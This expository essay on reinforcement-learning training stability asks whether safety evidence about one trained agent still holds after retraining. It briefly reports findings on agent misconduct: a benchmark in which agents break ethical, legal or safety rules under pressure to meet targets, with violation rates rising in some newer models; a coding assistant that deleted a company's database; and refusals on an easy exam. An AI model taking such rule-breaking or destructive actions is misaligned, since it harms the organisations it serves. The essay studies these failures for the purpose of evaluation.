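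A Lyapunov penalty restricts how fast whole sequences of states move apart. If the Lyapunov exponent is k, a tiny difference between two states grows by a factor of about e^k at each step. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added such a penalty to Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains on predicted experience. From each starting state, the model predicts three possible futures, and the penalty increases with the variation between them. The researchers trained three agents per task with and without the penalty. These are the results for five of the seven tasks:

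| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a target | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Swinging up a pole | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Two-legged robot, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Cheetah robot, running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

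The penalty brought the exponent below zero, where small differences shrink over time, on only one of the seven tasks. For the standing robot, the time a small difference takes to double rose from about 4 steps to 11. That is a clear improvement, but an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so tiny differences still have time to become large. When the researchers added noise to the observations, the penalty improved scores on four of six tasks and changed them little on the other two.

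*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) describes a later method that was more effective with one algorithm. The method picks the best of a trained agent's 128 attempts at the task, then fine-tunes the agent with a reward for staying close to that attempt. For a humanoid robot trained to walk with SAC, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.0034, while the score rose slightly, from 920 to 940. At those rates, a difference of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 50 steps before fine-tuning and about 2,700 steps after it, longer than an episode.

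Across six tasks, the exponents of SAC agents fell by factors of 8 to 56. The paper describes roughly tenfold reductions for both SAC and PPO, but by its own figures, PPO's exponents fell by factors of only 1.3 to 3.2 on five tasks and rose slightly on the sixth. PPO's scores also fell on all five tasks for which the paper gives both scores. PPO had barely learned the three humanoid tasks, so even its best attempts there were probably poor examples to follow.

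These methods could in theory make training less fragile. A difference between two sequences of states grows like e^(kt) over t steps, while discounting multiplies its effect on the return by g^t. The discounted effect shrinks over time if k is below −ln g, which is about 0.01 when g = 0.99. Young and Pugeault cite a proof that the return can change abruptly with the policy's weights when k is above this value, so one update may have a large effect. GIFT brought k below 0.01 for SAC agents on five of six tasks, while the earlier penalty did so on one of seven.

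It is still unclear whether lower exponents lead to fewer failed runs. GIFT starts only after ordinary training has finished, and both studies used three seeds per task. On one humanoid task, SAC's exponent fell by a factor of 51 after GIFT, but the uncertainty in its score due to the seed grew from ±14 to ±94. An agent can thus become much steadier within each episode while its results vary more between runs.

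### How a penalty can move a critical value

The two-state problem shows exactly how a regulariser can move a critical value without removing it. A common regulariser penalises the squared size of the weights, which subtracts a × h × w from w at each update, where h is the penalty's strength. When every reward is zero, each update then multiplies w by

1 + a(2g − 1 − h)

The critical discount factor changes from 0.5 to (1 + h)/2. With h = 0.1, learning converges when the discount factor g is below 0.55 and still diverges when g is above 0.55. With h = 1, learning converges for every permitted g.

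A strong penalty may seem like a complete solution, but only because the right answer in this problem is zero. Suppose instead that g is 0.55, the step from the first state earns −0.1, and later rewards make the second state worth 2. The first state is worth −0.1 + 0.55 × 2 = 1, so w = 1 gives the correct value for both states. If the learner starts at w = 0 and updates only the first state, the result depends on h:

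| Penalty strength h | Long-run value of w |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | No limit |
| 0.11 | −10 |
| 0.2 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.11 |

When learning converges, it settles at w = −0.1/(h − 0.1), which is always negative. Every penalty strong enough to stop the divergence gives an estimate with the wrong sign, so guessing zero for both states would be more accurate.

Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, found similar failures in a problem with three states and two weights. For one distribution of training data, no penalty strength gave a better estimate than guessing zero. For another, the error grew without limit as the strength approached 0.063, so a small penalty could be worse than none. They also found sets of data distributions for which no single strength worked well. In reinforcement learning, the data change as the policy changes, so a strength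 that works early in training may fail later. A small penalty also increased the error in their experiment with a neural network.

*A Convergent Off-Policy Temporal Difference Algorithm* (2019) proves that a suitable penalty guarantees convergence, but describes the choice of the penalty's strength as critical. Other changes can be more effective. In the experiments in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021), a mild penalty did not make standard algorithms converge on a well-known difficult example, but computing the targets with a separate, slowly changing copy of the weights did, even without a penalty.

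Combining two stabilising methods can also slow learning too much. *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) describes a penalty that prevented divergence on a simple control problem. With the penalty added to TD3, an algorithm that already takes small steps, training never diverged but also never finished within the time limit.

The best strength for a regulariser can also vary between tasks. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a bonus for varied actions at five strengths, with ten PPO agents at each strength on each of two simulated physical systems. Up to an intermediate strength, the bonus made agents on both systems less sensitive to noisy observations. Stronger bonuses continued to help on one system but made agents on the other more sensitive.

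A program can adjust a regulariser's weight during training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this for methods that protect agents against deliberately altered observations. They treat robustness as a constraint and update the weight together with the policy. Nobody then has to choose a fixed weight, although someone usually has to choose a limit for the constraint. Their method aims to make the trained agent less sensitive to changes in its inputs, which doesn't necessarily mean fewer training runs will fail.

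### Regularisers and generated tasks

None of these experiments paired a regulariser with automatically generated probing tasks. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun came closest, but they worked with image classifiers and searched for bad training examples instead of new tasks.

Fixed benchmarks can make a regulariser look better than it is. If researchers tested the penalty with h = 0.1 only on two-state problems with zero rewards and discount factors below 0.55, learning would converge every time, and they might conclude that the penalty had made learning reliable. A search over discount factors and rewards would soon find problems where learning still diverges or converges to a wrong answer.

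## What sharp dependence on design implies for trusting a trained agent

Regularisers can reduce the number of failed runs, but none described so far guarantees that a new run will succeed. People still have to decide whether to rely on a particular agent, usually from test results. When small design changes can have large effects, it is unclear how far one agent's results apply to the retrained agent that replaces it.

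### The argument for concern

The argument has three premises:

1. A small change to a recipe, or only a new seed, can alter what a run learns.
2. Developers often change their recipes and retrain their agents.
3. Tests cover only some of the situations that an agent will meet.

If all three are true, evidence about one trained agent may not hold for its successor.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong if "can" isn't taken to mean "usually". A design change can also alter behavior without affecting the score. Models from different pretraining runs refused different harmful requests even when they shared their training data.

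Premise 2 is easy to confirm for language models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. One of them, DeepSeek, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it, through ten documented releases in 19 months. Other updates leave the weights unchanged but alter the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the numerical precision, any of which may affect behaviour.

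Without premise 3, the other two would cause little harm. If a test could cover every situation, a developer could run it on each new agent and ignore the old agent's results. In practice, people trust an agent partly because of its record outside the tests, such as a year of use without a serious accident, and a new agent has no such record.

Comparing benchmark scores may not fill this gap. Even if the old agent was safe in use and the new one matches its score, the benchmark may not measure whatever made the old agent safe. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why chains of inference like this can fail. Good evidence for each step supports the conclusion only if the steps fit together.

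An updated version of *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests the conclusion more directly. It compares older and newer models from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios, in which an agent under pressure to meet a performance target might break ethical, legal or safety rules to do so. The newer model had a lower rate of misconduct in five product lines and a higher rate in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

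Successive commercial models differ in many ways, so this comparison supports the conclusion but doesn't show that small changes caused the difference. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that fine-tuning a model for one narrow task may change which requests it refuses in other tasks.

Refusal patterns were broadly similar even between unrelated models, so an old agent's results are a reasonable first guess about the new one, but they can't replace testing it.

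### Three kinds of reliability

The word "reliable" can describe a recipe or a trained agent, and an agent can be reliable in one way but not in another:

| Kind of reliability | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe across runs | The recipe and the tests | The seed, and so the trained agent |
| An agent across situations | The trained agent | The task or its conditions |
| An agent across repeated attempts | The trained agent and the task | Chance events during each attempt |

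Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much a finished agent's performance varies between repeated attempts and under changed conditions. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, with random sampling turned off where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail.

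Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Most models coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when the same request came in different words. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which may partly reflect how the study scores consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

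(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0 for consistency, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, so a weak agent can be very consistent.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. This estimate averaged 86% for the same five models.

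These models' mistakes tend to recur on the same questions. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right 0.97^16, or 61%, of the time. If it instead got each question either always right or always wrong, the figure would be about 0.97^4, or 89%. The real average is much closer to 89%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got a question right four times out of four almost as often, at 97.5%. Its score for whole groups was lower, at 92.4%, because it kept failing particular questions. It is therefore very reliable across repeated attempts and somewhat less so across similar questions.

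Less accurate models fell further. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single tries but on 63.0% of whole groups, and about 4 points of that shortfall came from refusals.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People made mistakes too, answering correctly 91% of the time on the questions they tried.

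### Testing the finished agent

A strong objection to the argument for concern is that users deal with one trained agent, not the training recipe that produced it. If that agent works, it doesn't matter how many other training runs failed, and developers can find out whether it works by testing it.

The calculation for hidden failures among runs also works for repeated trials of one agent. If an agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate f is given by

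f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The limit is therefore about 1%. With 30 trials it would be 9.5%, and with 3,000 it would be 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of limit to decide whether a customer should accept an agent from a supplier who keeps its workings secret. The method needs no access to the weights or the recipe, so variation between runs doesn't affect it. It counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. If only safety counted, an agent could get a perfect record by ending every episode immediately.

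The objection is therefore right about a fixed agent, but the limit of 1% holds only if the trials are independent. Asking 75 questions four times each gives 300 trials, but if the agent always repeats its answers, they count as only 75, and the limit rises to 3.9%. The trials must also resemble the situations in which people will use the agent. GS and colleagues repeat the test at many levels of noise in the agent's observations and actions, and approve the agent only for the levels at which it passes.

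A limit of 1% may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses. In the calculation, all failures also have the same weight, whether the agent misspells a name or deletes a company's database, as one coding assistant did in an incident that Rabanser and colleagues mention.

The risk that an agent completes a dangerous task over many attempts depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failed one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a harmful task with four stages in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. A tester starts the agent at each stage ten times, and it fails every time. If a failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results give 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the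 agent keeps its progress, they give the same confidence for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was in the test, which can't be checked from the test results.

### What retraining removes

The f in the calculation is the failure rate of the tested agent. Retraining produces a new agent with its own failure rate, and the 300 trials don't establish a limit on that rate.

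Suppose 10% of a training recipe's runs produce an agent that fails one task in five, while the rest produce agents that never fail. An agent that passes all of 300 trials is almost certainly one of the good ones, since a bad one would almost never pass them all. If the developer then retrains with a new seed, the new agent still has a 10% chance of being bad.

By the same formula, the old test provides little evidence about the recipe, because each trial is now a run and the developer has seen only one. With one success in one trial, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad runs is 1 − 0.05, or 95%. Testing the same agent another thousand times wouldn't lower that limit.

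Developers usually know more than this about their recipes, from earlier versions and from how training went. They can also run the same 300 trials on the new agent, and if it passes, the limit of 1% applies again. Evidence from outside the tests, such as the old agent's year of safe use, is harder to replace.

### Keeping the best of several agents

Another objection is that developers can train several agents and keep the best one, which turns variation between runs into an advantage. This helps, especially when some runs fail outright, because developers can discard those runs.

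However, the winner's score will be too high. Suppose a developer trains ten agents whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and luck in the test adds an error with the same standard deviation. The winner will on average score about 4.4 points above the mean of the ten, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), but only half of that lead will be real. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the winning configuration's score was consistently too high in experiments with 11 open-weight models. Testing the winner again on new questions removes this bias.

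When agents score equally on a test, new questions of the same kind won't reveal which ones rely on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. If ten agents all score 99% and three rely on such a shortcut, choosing by score leaves a 30% chance of picking one of the three. To distinguish them, we need a test on which the shortcut fails.

### Recipes that are stable

Many recipes are stable. The tool-using agents and the offline goal-reaching learners, for example, gave similar results with different seeds. The fragility of some recipes is therefore not enough reason to assume that another is fragile.

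This is a good reason to judge each recipe separately, but each judgment still needs evidence. A developer can't tell from one run whether a recipe is stable. Developers also have to show that the behaviour that matters is stable, not only the score.

### Evidence a developer could provide

A developer who wants others to trust a series of retrained agents could reasonably publish four things.

Listing the results of several training runs separately would show how much the agents differ. Rare failures take many runs to find, so the number of runs should depend on how much harm a bad agent could do.

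Developers should run the same safety tests on the agent from the worst training run as on the agent they plan to release. If the worst agent passes, a retrained one will probably pass too. If it fails, developers will know what to look for in future agents.

A sweep around the chosen settings would show whether the recipe is close to a point where training breaks down. The developer could, for example, halve and double the learning rate, then do the same with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the web-agent experiments, a sweep like this showed that doubling one learning rate made the agent useless.

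Testing the agent again after each update would show how its behavior changed. *RADE* (2026) recommends using both a permanent and a fresh set of test cases, and measuring the share of requests that two versions handle differently, for instance when one answers and the other refuses. Suppose each version refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, but only 30 of these are the same. The refusal rate hasn't changed, yet the versions differ on 40 requests, including 20 that only the new version answers. The developer can then inspect those 40. This measure misses cases where both versions answer but one answer is wrong, so the developer also has to check for correctness.

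The tests should use the settings that customers will use. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for whole groups of questions fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when the same weights were run with low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Its single-try score fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%.

How often to repeat the full set of tests is a matter of judgement. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), which concerns medical AI, recommends treating every modification as a new model. That makes sense for a diagnostic tool that changes twice a year, but it would be expensive for a chatbot that changes every week. Abraham and Bucknall propose a graded system in which a large shift in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. Smaller drifts in behaviour would require updated documentation,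 and a change to a component such as a filter would require a public record. Even this system needs a quick test after every update to detect shifts in behaviour.

A developer can also keep track of which test results still apply. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests recording the version of every component used in each safety check, and marking the check as out of date when one of those components changes. For example, a robot's software may express movements as fractions of a typical range. If an update changes that range, the same safety limit of 0.5 will allow a different physical movement.

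Current practice falls well short of this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies document substantial new evaluations for major releases. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests. Such a check seems technically feasible, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code computed from its contents.

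The amount of evidence needed to trust an agent should also depend on how it will be used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that acts alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work a person checks first. An assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful to a programmer who reads its code, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unsupervised.

### Models too expensive to train twice

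The most practical objection is that repeated training would cost too much. Training one of the largest language models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that developers can train at this scale only once. Asking for ten runs, or a sweep of the learning rate, would be unrealistic.

The obvious substitute is to train smaller models with a scaled-down version of the recipe. These can predict average performance well. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. Predictions for particular tasks are less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance followed the expected trend closely in only 39% of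 the cases examined, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Small models can also make a large one seem more or less fragile than it will be. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many random combinations of settings at several model sizes and measured how well each model predicted text. The share of combinations that came close to the best result was 7.9% with 4 million parameters and 28.1% with 134 million. A developer who relied on the smallest models would have overestimated how sensitive the larger ones were. The study covers only pretraining, so reinforcement learning may behave differently.

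All-or-nothing outcomes can also produce the opposite error. If a developer's small models fail at a task with every seed, the developer could wrongly conclude that the seed doesn't matter. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest models failed with every seed, and only larger ones succeeded with some seeds and failed with others. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms that chance affects when language models acquire some abilities, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

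König and colleagues stress that small runs alone can't show whether their results hold at a larger scale. Checking this takes at least a few larger runs. A developer could measure the variation between seeds at three or four sizes and see whether it shrinks or grows. This would be useful evidence, but applying the trend to larger sizes would still be extrapolation.

The cost objection is also weaker for the later stages of training, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually take far less computing power than pretraining. A developer can often repeat these stages several times from the same pretrained model. The repeats don't show variation that arises in pretraining, but most updates don't introduce that variation either, because developers can retrain an agent many times before they replace its pretrained model.
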